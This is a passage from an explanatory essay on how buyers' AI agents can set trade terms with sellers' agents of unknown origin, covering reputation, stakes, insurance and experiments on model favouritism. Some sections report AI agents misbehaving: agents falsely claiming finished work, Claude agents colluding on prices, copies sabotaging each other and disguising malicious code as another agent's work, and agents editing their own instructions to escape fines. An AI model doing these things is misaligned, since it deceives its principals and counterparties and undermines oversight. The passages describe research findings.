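A surrogate goal shouldn't have much effect on an agent's choices when no one is making a threat. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent response is harder to identify when an agent has more options, such as running its own advertisements.

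The threatener also has to believe in the goal. If Alice thinks it's a trick, she will threaten the advertisements after all. Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since telling people invites threats, so it's easier to announce the goal before adopting it. The new goal should also leave threats about as attractive as before. Threateners would make more threats if threats became more attractive, and might punish the agent's maker for adopting the goal if threats became less attractive.

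Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. Once it cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect the sphere with a second surrogate, or to stop caring about it. Baumann suggests making the agent value keeping its current goals, but concedes that it isn't clear how.

A surrogate goal is a form of strategic delegation, because the maker deliberately gives the agent a goal that the maker doesn't share. But unlike a minimum price, a surrogate goal isn't meant to take anything from the other side. So a counterparty that discovers that an agent's goals differ from its maker's shouldn't assume that the maker is trying to exploit it.

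### Evidence of purpose

An agent's instructions are the most obvious evidence of its purpose, but they are a poor guide to what it will do. Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap", in which a principal commits to fair dealing but the agent works out its own bargaining strategy as it runs. It may claim to have finished a job that it hasn't, or exaggerate how badly it needs a shared resource. An unfair demand therefore doesn't prove that the maker intended it, but the maker is still the right party to complain to because it can change the agent.

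A minimum price set in ordinary software is more reliable, but the buyer still has to know that this software makes the decision. A commenter in gwillen's discussion pointed out that for any program that behaves well in tests and shows its source code on request, there could be another that does both and then acts differently when it matters. The hardware attestation described earlier reduces this risk. But even a perfect check of the code would show only that the agent can't go below $1,150, not why Northlight chose that figure.

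An agent's conduct gives some clues about what it was made for. If it calls $1,150 its final price for a lens and then offers $1,050 after the buyer refuses, the limit was probably a tactic, though the seller may have learned something about the market. It would be stronger evidence if the agent offered other customers the same lens for less. An agent that never lowers its price could have been made either to state its real limit or to bluff.

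Evidence about costs is more useful, because it bears directly on the reason for the limit. Schelling observed that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, and gave the example of letting the other side see accounts audited by a reputable firm. Northlight could show an invoice for the lens, or have an auditor sign a credential confirming what it paid.

Buyers can also learn from what Northlight chooses to prove. A maker that sets a rigid minimum price as a tactic wants buyers to know about the minimum, since hiding it would gain little, but doesn't want them to know the reason for it. A maker with high costs benefits if buyers know both. An agent that offers proof of its minimum price but not of its maker's costs therefore deserves some suspicion. This isn't conclusive, because honest firms also keep their costs from competitors, but an auditor could confirm that a price is close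 to cost without publishing the figures.

If the auditor confirms that Northlight paid $1,100 for this lens, not $800, then $1,150 splits a $100 gain evenly, and the buyer should accept it every time. If Northlight proves only that its agent can't go lower, the buyer should keep accepting it 57% of the time.

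## Setting terms when the maker stays unknown

Many sellers won't prove their costs or name a company. The agent in the original $1,000 case shows 40 ratings, which it could have written itself, and doesn't say who made it. If 75% of such sellers deliver, refusing usually means that both sides miss a deal that would benefit them. The buyer can instead look for terms that protect it even if it never identifies the maker.

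In most markets, reputation provides much of that protection. But when a new name is free, a cheat can swap a bad record for a blank one, so buyers can't safely treat a blank record much better than a bad one.

### Newcomers' dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a market loses from this. In their model, many traders meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After every round, some traders leave and the same number of newcomers replace them.

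If nobody can change names, traders can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke this rule in the last round and cooperating with everyone else. The rule fails when traders can change names freely, because a trader can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The traders could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. That works in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental move would then end all cooperation permanently.

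Friedman and Resnick found a convention, "paying your dues", that still works when traders make mistakes. Veterans cooperate with each other. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may cheat. A trader who cheats and then changes names becomes a newcomer and has to pay these dues again, which cancels the gain from cheating. If the average trader stays for ten rounds, their formula implies that veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

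Part of the dues is wasted, because the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1. If α is the share of traders who leave after each round, the market loses about α / (2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce.

| Average stay | Share of possible gains lost |
| --- | --- |
| 100 rounds | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds | 5% |
| 4 rounds | 14% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does noticeably better in a large market where people sometimes make mistakes. Under any convention that works, veterans must be better off than newcomers by at least the profit from cheating once. The most efficient way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. A slow start, in which newcomers trade only small amounts, is less efficient because newcomers give up good deals and nobody else benefits.

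Newcomers to online trading often have to accept worse terms. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and a new seller may have to settle for lower prices. When strangers swapped cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to send first. Under that custom, the anonymous seller would ship the lens before the buyer paid.

Honest newcomers bear this burden because others might cheat, and suspicion can also drive them away. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for parents of premature babies. After someone deceived the group for months, it began checking that members were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

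AI agents may be worse off than the traders in the model. A human seller can spread the dues over years of business, but an agent that exists for one task has no later deals to recover them from. Its principal could pay the dues once and let all its agents share one record. Buyers would then need a reliable way to link each agent to that record, even if they never learned the principal's name.

A market could also charge an entry fee. If all traders were alike, the fee would waste nothing, because the money would only change hands. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps out honest people with less money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to a poor trader as to a wealthy one, so no single fee suits both.

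### Identifiers issued once per person

Friedman and Resnick propose a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a pseudonym that an issuer gives each person only once in a given market. Taking one is optional, but buyers distrust anyone who uses a replaceable name, so honest traders choose the permanent one. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues or real names.

The issuer doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a *blind signature*, with an envelope and carbon paper:

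- The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
- The issuer checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the outside without opening the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
- The applicant takes out the letter and can now show other traders a pseudonym that the issuer has signed.

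In the electronic version, a random number hides the applicant's new public key in the same way. The issuer might still guess who is behind a pseudonym that appears minutes after someone applied, so applicants should wait a random amount of time before using it.

This resembles proof of personhood and has the same problems with companies and with people who sell their credentials. But if a credential sells for $50, a new name costs a cheat $50 instead of nothing, which helps a little.

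A permanent name also makes it hard to recover from a mistake. If an attacker hijacks a small shop's agent for an afternoon, the shop can't start again with a clean record. Buyers can reduce the harm by ignoring old offences, as they do after one round under the model's simple rule.

### When a good reputation tempts an agent to cheat

Permanent names give an agent a reason to protect its reputation, but they don't guarantee that it will. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model an agent that can do honest work or betray its customers once and start again. Its reputation has a *level*, which is how good its ratings are, and a *maturity*, which is how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1.

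Level and maturity together determine how much business the agent gets. In the paper's simulations, the amount is the square root of their product. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.01 gets about 9% of the maximum. At the same level, an agent with a maturity of 0.8 gets 85%.

In each period the agent compares working honestly with cheating. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its business and keeps its reputation. If it cheats, it takes a large share of the money customers have entrusted to it, loses any stake, pays a reset cost and continues with a damaged record or a new name. The reset cost includes registering a name and can also include the effort of finding customers again.

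This example puts the paper's baseline numbers in dollars. The busiest agents handle $1,000 of customers' money per period and keep 6% as a fee. A cheat takes 70% of what it is handling and pays $50 to start again, but then gets only $10 of business per period. Money that arrives one period later is worth 10% less. The table shows the total value of each plan in the limiting case where records change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. The totals leave out the cost of doing good work.

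| Business per period | Stake | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | None | $240 | $235 |
| $1,000 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | $100, which costs the agent $3 per period to tie up | $570 | $555 |

Without a stake, the agent with more business cheats and the other stays honest, even though the first has more reputation to lose. A better reputation brings in future fees, but it also gives the agent more money to steal. In this example, one theft yields 70% of the agent's business, while the fees from staying honest forever are worth only 60%. If later money lost only 5% of its value per period, the fees would be worth 120%, and a better reputation would make the agent more honest. An agent with frequent customers is closer to the second case because it waits less time for its next fee.

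A buyer should therefore compare an agent's record with the total money it is holding for all its customers, not just with the buyer's own order.

A cheat may also keep its old name. One bad rating barely lowers an average built on a thousand good ones, and the long record still attracts customers. Gatta and colleagues show that, other things equal, cheating is more attractive when some of the reputation survives than when the cheat has to start again from nothing. In their simulations, forcing cheats to start again generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating was profitable. So a market needs to display proven fraud prominently instead of averaging it into a score.

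### What stakes do to honesty and effort

In the last row of the table, a modest stake makes the busy agent honest again. In the same limiting case, Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the stake never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as the cost of tying up the money is less than the agent's fee. They leave larger stakes for later work but suspect these could backfire by making honest business unprofitable.

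Even when a stake deters an agent from stealing, it can lead the agent to do mediocre work. An honest agent spends money on quality because good ratings bring more business. If every extra sale requires a larger stake, extra business is worth less to the agent, so it has less reason to do good work. In the model, effort never rises with the stake and may fall.

Effort also tends to fall as an agent's ratings improve, because there is less to gain from improving them further. It tends to rise as the agent's record gets longer. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on the stake, or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for.

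Nobody has yet tested this theory on a market of real agents. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses its stake.

### How large a stake the seller needs

A simplified condition is enough for a single deal. It is not a formula from the paper. It ignores interest and the cost of tying money up, and it adds a chance that the cheat gets away with it. For a seller who cares only about money, honesty pays when

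chance of detection × (lost future business + reset cost + stake) > gain from cheating

*AME* (2026), which studies payments to contributors in generative AI markets, uses the same idea. It multiplies the chance of detection by the future revenue a cheat would lose and finds that a large enough loss can replace most of the stake.

Suppose the seller's 40 ratings bring in $300 more business than a new name would, and a new name costs almost nothing. The seller gains $1,000 if it takes the payment and sends nothing. If detection is certain, the stake has to exceed $700 to make cheating unprofitable, because $300 + $700 = $1,000. If the chance of detection is 80%, the stake has to exceed $950, because 0.8 × ($300 + $950) = $1,000.

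A seller like Northlight, which paid $800 for the lens, would make $200 by delivering it, so it would gain only $800 more by cheating. A buyer who knew this could accept a stake of $500 or $700. But the buyer usually can't tell whether the seller has a lens at all, so $1,000 is safer.

If the buyer can prove that a parcel never arrived, detection is nearly certain. The chance of detection can be much lower for other work. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of agents, estimates how often different checks would catch work that has the right format but the wrong content. The last column applies the condition above to those estimates, assuming the same $1,000 gain and $300 of lost business.

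| Check | Estimated chance of detection | Stake needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software compares the hash of the output | About 0 | No stake is enough |
| Several agents repeat the work and a language model judges the results | 33% to 67% | $1,190 to $2,730 |
| A person reviews the work | 70% to 90% | $810 to $1,130 |

These are estimates, but they show why a stake that suits a lens may be useless for a security audit. If nobody can tell a good audit from a bad one, the auditor's agent can post a stake of any size and never lose it.

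Someone also has to hold the money and decide when the seller loses it. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds only in a footnote, because a bond needs a central authority to rule on misconduct. The holder should be independent of both sides, since a buyer could falsely claim that the lens never arrived. As with Werbach's bond, the holder has to limit how many orders one stake covers at once.

The buyer should ask to receive the stake if the seller cheats. Some systems destroy it instead, which deters cheating equally well but doesn't compensate anyone. With an 80% chance of proving its case, the buyer expects to recover $760 of a $950 stake, so it loses $240 on average when nothing arrives. The buyer then needs only a 55% chance of delivery to break even. Sellers who name nobody deliver 75% of the time, so the deal is worth about $90 to the buyer even if the stake deters no cheating.

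But a seller that needs $1,000 in advance to buy stock is unlikely to have $950 to spare. Stakes suit established sellers better because one deposit can back many deals, one after another, whereas escrow delays every payment.

The condition also gives the largest prepayment that needs no stake. With $300 of business to lose and an 80% chance of detection, a seller who keeps the money without delivering expects to lose $240, so doing this gains nothing if the prepayment is $240 or less. The buyer could therefore offer $240 now and $760 on delivery. The seller then has to trust the buyer to pay the rest, but a courier who collects payment at the door can solve that.

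### A limit that sybils can't raise

A buyer's own limit doesn't help much if the seller has forty other names and the buyer's agent deals with all of them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits how much a group of dishonest agents can take in total. Like the maximum-flow rule for reputation, the system measures trust along chains of earlier dealings.

Each link in the network has a capacity, the amount one agent trusts another with. The system allows a payment only if links with enough spare capacity lead from the buyer to the seller. In the paper's example, one attacker runs several sybils and connects them to each other with links of 1,000. Only two links lead from honest agents to the sybils, each with a capacity of 10. Honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk with the group at any moment, however many sybils it contains.

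The system also prevents two buyers from relying on the same trust at once. If one payment uses 8 of a link's 10 units, only 2 remain until that buyer reports the result. A good report frees the 8 units and creates a new direct link of 8 from the buyer to the seller. A neutral report only frees the units, and a bad report removes them permanently. The 40 sybils in the earlier example couldn't each get a $200 credit limit from the same purchase here, because the first $200 payment would use up the link.

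Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on artificial networks and on one derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated parts of the Ethereum network as dishonest and attached up to 10,000 sybils to each. The amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links from honest agents. Two simpler rules, which set limits by the number or value of good ratings, allowed 10,000 times as much. Approving a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 over a single direct link and about 2.6 times that over a chain of eight, which is trivial for a $1,000 lens.

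The guarantee depends on a set of starting nodes called TrustRoots, which the system assumes are honest. They supply the first links, so somebody has to choose them well. A new seller can get a link from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee, and the link's capacity equals the fee. A seller who pays $20 can at first receive only $20 at a time. The fee is another form of newcomers' dues, and it makes sybils expensive because an attacker who wants $1,000 of starting trust has to pay $1,000, whether under one name or fifty.

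The system has other limits:

- It caps the loss at one moment, not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a bad audit before the deadline for reporting, the trust becomes available again and the same seller can cheat someone else.
- A seller can increase its limit with good reports from honest buyers and cheat later.
- A malicious buyer can tie up other agents' trust by making payments and not reporting the results.

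It also rejects many honest payments when the network has few links. In a sample of 100 requests on the Ethereum network, the links couldn't carry 44, and the system approved only 50 even with its loosest tested limits on the length and number of chains. No request was for more than about $12, so a $1,000 prepayment would almost certainly have failed. Nearly all requests succeeded on artificial networks with many more links, so the idea may suit a mature market better than the one that existed in 2026.

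### Agents with no reachable owner

The makers discussed so far are unknown, but they still exist and could lose customers or money. Sometimes there may be nobody to find. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. Someone may have released the agent deliberately, its owner may have died, or its maker may be in a country such as North Korea, where foreign courts have no power.

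A court could still make the maker pay if someone later identified it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that breaks away from its parent company, and argues that the law could hold the company strictly liable even if the company couldn't have foreseen or prevented the break. That doesn't help a buyer who can't find the company.

Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold capital. They give three conditions for this to work. The agent needs a lasting identity, so that the agent that cheats is the one that loses the money. It has to value money, which is likely if it needs to pay for computing power. And courts have to be able to seize its assets. AI agents currently can't legally own anything, though people already run agents that control cryptocurrency wallets.

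Each condition is easy to get around. An agent might act through several legal identities, so that a fine on one barely affects it, or pay a person with no money to open an account for it. It might even edit its own instructions so that fines no longer deter it. Timing is also a problem, because an agent that needs capital to register must have earned or borrowed the money while still unregistered. The proposed A-corp doesn't solve this, because it requires a human owner.

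Cowen and Pearson expect a capital requirement to make mostly well-behaved agents more careful but to have little effect on malicious ones. They also worry that it could teach agents to treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and leave the most money-hungry agents with the most power.

These doubts are about deterrence. Compensation is simpler, because a buyer can collect from a deposit whether or not the agent cared about losing it. Rajagopalan, whom Cowen and Pearson quote, compares this with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship even if its owner is unknown or bankrupt. A buyer mainly needs to know whether someone independent holds enough money to cover this deal. Capital that the agent controls is much less useful, because the agent can move it before anyone complains.

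Insurance could pay claims that the agent can't. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that an agent's human sponsor be liable at first, with insurance and stakes gradually taking over. But an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to insure itself against claims it will never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law has to make insurance compulsory in such cases. A private buyer can impose much the same requirement by refusing to prepay an uninsured seller.

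Even if the buyer doesn't ask who made the agent, the insurer probably will, because the price of that insurance depends on the answer. If 25% of anonymous sellers don't deliver, an insurer has to charge at least $250 to guarantee a $1,000 refund. An honest seller who makes $200 on the lens can't afford that, but a cheat will pay $250 to collect $1,000. As honest sellers leave, the insurer has to raise the premium further. For sellers who name a traceable company, 95% of whom deliver, the same cover could cost little more than $50.

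Cowen and Pearson add that an agent could abandon its identity after a claim, which would leave the insurer without the claims history it needs to set premiums. The market is also young. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary business policies whose insurers haven't priced it. It describes large policies written specifically for agents as achievable by 2030. A buyer in 2026 should therefore ask to see a policy that names this kind of loss.

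Governments could also tell companies not to serve unregistered agents. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) points out that payments pass through a small number of institutions that can see and block them. Cowen and Pearson would start with computing power, which every agent needs. They also consider making anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for its conduct. Both measures put the burden on the companies and people an agent deals with, and small shops would find the checks hardest. The measures would also push some agents towards privately owned hardware and suppliers that don't check.

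### Choosing terms for the lens

For a buyer that can inspect the lens when it arrives, escrow at $30 is usually the best offer to an anonymous seller. At a 75% chance of delivery, escrow is worth $120 on average, compared with $90 for either a $950 stake or a $240 prepayment. An honest newcomer still has to wait for its money, but it keeps the sale. If the seller can't wait, the buyer can propose the stake or the prepayment instead.

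A small trial purchase protects the buyer only if the amount at risk is less than the seller would lose by cheating. An American buyer also has to make sure the escrow service or another intermediary has checked the hidden seller against sanctions lists.

| What the buyer knows about the maker | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| A traceable company, with assets or an insurer that would cover a refund | Ordinary terms, including prepayment |
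| No name, but an independent holder has the seller's money | Stake of more than $700 if detection is certain, or $950 if it is 80% likely |
| No name or stake, but a genuine record worth about $300 in future business | Small trial, with no more than $240 at risk |
| Nothing reliable, but the buyer can inspect the goods | Escrow |
| Nothing reliable, and the seller rejects these terms or the buyer can't judge the goods | Refusal |

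## Testing how AI agents treat counterparties of different origin

A buyer who leaves these choices to an AI agent needs to know it will make them as intended. A language model that is told who made the other agent might become more generous or more suspicious for reasons the buyer never chose. Researchers measure this by changing what they tell a model about the other agent while keeping that agent's behaviour the same.

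Most such experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the name of the other agent's model or an arbitrary group label. There is very little evidence on how agents respond to another agent's owner or purpose, though these matter more to someone deciding whether to prepay for a lens.

### Games against a supposed copy

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a *public goods game*. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. If both contribute everything, each earns 16 points that round, compared with 10 if neither contributes. But each player earns more by keeping its points, whatever the other does.

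Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play against Qwen3. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told it to pursue the common good or to maximise its own score, or gave it neither instruction.

When told their counterparty was a copy of themselves, models with selfish instructions usually contributed more and models with cooperative instructions usually contributed less, though Llama 4 followed no clear pattern. When GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 both had selfish instructions, being told this raised their contributions by 3.0 and 3.3 points out of 10.

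These effects mostly disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and stopped asking for the models' reasoning. No average difference was larger than 1.3 points, and the two selfish models contributed only 0.1 and 0.5 points more. In a third experiment with four real copies, a cooperative Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew their name, whereas in the first experiment it had usually contributed slightly less. So the name can matter, but its effect depends on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the other player. Some of the first result may be a reaction to the test, since Sonnet 4's reasoning in one game included a remark about "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and the opponent's name.

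### Group labels and observed conduct

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested newer models and separated the effect of a label from the effect of what an agent has seen. Eight agents, split at random into groups with names such as Blue and Gold, shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it could also keep points for itself, and in the other it could not, so favouring its group did not reduce its own points.

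Chen also replaced the real ten rounds with invented histories. In one, each group had favoured its own members. Another was the same, except that the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider generous. The table shows favouritism, the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the outsider.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | Each group had favoured its own | The same, but the outsider had been generous and the insider stingy |
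| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −4.0 |

The results in the first column resemble those of earlier studies, which reported strong loyalty to meaningless groups. Most of that loyalty disappears when the giver has to give something up, and three of the newest models never showed it. Older findings about labels, including those on GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, are therefore a poor guide to how the best agents of late 2026 behave.

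The last column is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to judge a seller by its own record. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models put the individual's behaviour ahead of its group, and only the four smallest did the opposite. More worryingly, GPT-6 Astra divides points evenly by default but copies favouritism after reading a history in which each group favours its own, though Opus 5.5 mostly did not. A buyer's agent could pick up favouritism in the same way from a marketplace's public records, and someone with enough sybils could presumably stage those records.

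*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) used the names of real model families instead of arbitrary group names like Chen's. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models, had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. No agent gained from supporting a member of its own family. When the agents could see family names, they split into camps by name. Across the cooperative tasks, their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more text to reach a decision.

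The agents still formed camps by name when the researchers shuffled the names, so that an agent labelled Qwen was really another model. They also formed camps when the labels were colours such as teal and maroon. The agents therefore can't have been responding only to a maker's reputation or a familiar style of writing. But they had nothing to lose by their choices, which is the condition under which Chen found the largest label effects, and the models were fairly small. It is not yet known whether stronger agents would form camps with money at stake.

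*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a milder effect when it measured how often models go along with a majority of other agents. They did so 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the majority's identity, and 16.4% when the majority belonged to their own model family. Ten of the twelve models went along more often with their own family, but the average difference could be due to chance. A comparable experiment with people found a rise from 32% to 58%.

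### Judging a seller's text

A shopping agent that compares sellers has to rely mostly on their descriptions. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

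This could mean that models prefer their own writing, or that they share a taste for a certain style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could test this because the same five models had both written the texts and chosen between them. If each model preferred its own text, it should have chosen that text more often than predicted from its general preference for model-written text and the text's general appeal. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points, so any preference for their own text was small compared with the shared taste.

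Żatuchin also examined an earlier experiment in which models answered questions using either a retrieved text or one written by a model. The preference for a model's own text was about 15 points. But that text repeated what the model would have answered anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the preference came from the text's content or its authorship. Both experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages may not hold for current shopping agents. If agents still share a preference for model-written text, a human seller who writes their own listing is at a disadvantage with every buyer's agent, whoever made it.

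Attaching a maker's name to the text can have a larger effect. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini judge blog posts under true and false labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. Some preference scores moved by 50 percentage points. Gemini itself gave text higher scores when it carried Claude's name, which looks more like deference to a reputation than loyalty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes the experiment because using real model names can't separate the effects of reputation and loyalty.

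More recent evidence is mixed. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival, while Gemini scored a different text 0.28 lower under rivals' labels. The first round of that work used only four texts, too few to establish a general pattern. But it shows that the direction of a judge's bias may vary between documents, so a test that uses a single product description could mislead.

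### What developers instruct their agents to do

Developers' published instructions mostly concern whose orders an agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. An agent on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

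Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to counterparty agents if they are courteous too, but Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions and can treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. These defaults depend on the other agent's conduct, not its maker, so they don't favor another Claude.

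Origin does matter in two situations. When one Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. Their replies are only information, so the first Claude doesn't have to obey any instructions in them. Claude should also distrust unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, since people may impersonate the company to manipulate Claude, so a seller's agent shouldn't get special treatment for saying that Anthropic sent it.

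The constitution lets the operator set most of the buyer's policy. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and there clearly is one for "don't prepay a seller without a credential." Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance for work among several agents.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "chain of command", which settles conflicts between instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. Under the May 2024 version, as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information. By that rule, a buyer's agent shouldn't obey an order to pay in a seller's message that arrives through a tool. OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for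 revenue, which would be hard to reconcile with steering users towards sellers that run on OpenAI's models.

### Favouritism and collusion

The main danger of a policy based on origin is that agents from one maker start to favor each other. A buyer's agent could accept a worse price from a copy of itself, at its principal's expense. If most buyers' agents run on one company's model and prefer sellers whose agents do too, even just to break ties, other sellers will have to switch to that model to stay in business, and it will gain customers without being any better.

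Agents running on the same model can also collude without any rule to favour each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight Claude agents sold goods in a simulated market, all paying the same wholesale price and each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

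Hiding the sellers' identities would not have prevented this, because agents built on the same model tend to reach the same conclusion when they face the same situation. A buyer that collects quotes from five unrelated firms may therefore get less competition than it expects if all five use one model. The buyer thus has a reason to learn which models the sellers use and to seek quotes from agents built on different ones. Anthropic tested only groups of Claude agents, though, so its results don't show whether mixed groups would collude less.

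A common maker doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible jobs on a shared server. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. All the models tested began to sabotage their copies, and some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other, the copies all betrayed each other at the same time. So a buyer's agent has little reason to trust a seller's agent just because they share a model.

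Recognising a trustworthy maker also has a benefit to weigh against these dangers, since it can make prepayment worthwhile. But that benefit comes from knowing which company runs the agent and answers for its debts. Knowing who developed the language model adds little, because honest and dishonest shops can rent the same model.

A buyer can therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the favouritism by judging an agent by its operator's record rather than its model's brand. The model still matters in some cases, such as when the quality of a security audit depends on it, or when it has a known flaw that lets strangers hijack it. It is also risky for every supplier to use the same model, even a trustworthy one, because its mistakes would affect them all at once.

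Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only the facts about each other that matter for the task, while separate software keeps the providers' identities for routing and accountability. In the lens purchase, ordinary software could check the seller's credential and then give the buyer's agent only a limit, such as "prepay up to $1,000" or "escrow only". The agent would negotiate within that limit without seeing a brand name.

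Some evidence suggests that leaving the limit to the language model would work less well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent may similarly explain an 83% threshold correctly and then ignore it in a long negotiation.

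But the software can't detect that a seller has described the same lens in two different ways. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could catch the lies by comparing reports. Even as the lying increased, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The better agents can therefore supply useful evidence about conduct, which the software could use to lower a limit.

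### Designing a test

An agent's explanation of its policy is weak evidence that it applies the policy fairly, so a buyer who wants to know has to test what the agent does with money. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, provides an open-source simulated market in which agents find each other, negotiate and pay. One purpose of the market is to study how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. A tester could add sellers of known and unknown origin to such a market.

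The main test presents the same seller twice and changes only its origin. The goods, price, messages and past record must stay identical. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) used a similar method for agents with different personas, attributing the same wrong answer to a peer from the agent's own group or to an outsider. Any difference in how often the agent accepted the answer must come from the peer's identity. The tester should also include sellers with no label and sellers with a meaningless one, such as a colour. If an agent favours "teal" sellers as strongly as those from its own maker, it is responding to group membership rather than reputation.

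Each pair should appear in both orders. In the data that Żatuchin analysed, one model chose the first description 92% of the time in some comparisons, and another chose the second about 90% of the time. The tester should also try several wordings of the prompts, since a result that depends on one wording won't hold in a real market. Rewriting Chen's task in plainer prose removed the effect of past conduct on GPT-4.1 mini.

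To draw conclusions about language models in general, researchers should test more models before running more trials. Żatuchin calculated how likely various designs are to detect a 5-point preference for a model's own text. Eight models with 200 trials for each combination of writer and chooser (12,800 in total) would detect it 86% of the time. Five models would need 3,000 trials per combination (75,000 in total) to do about as well.

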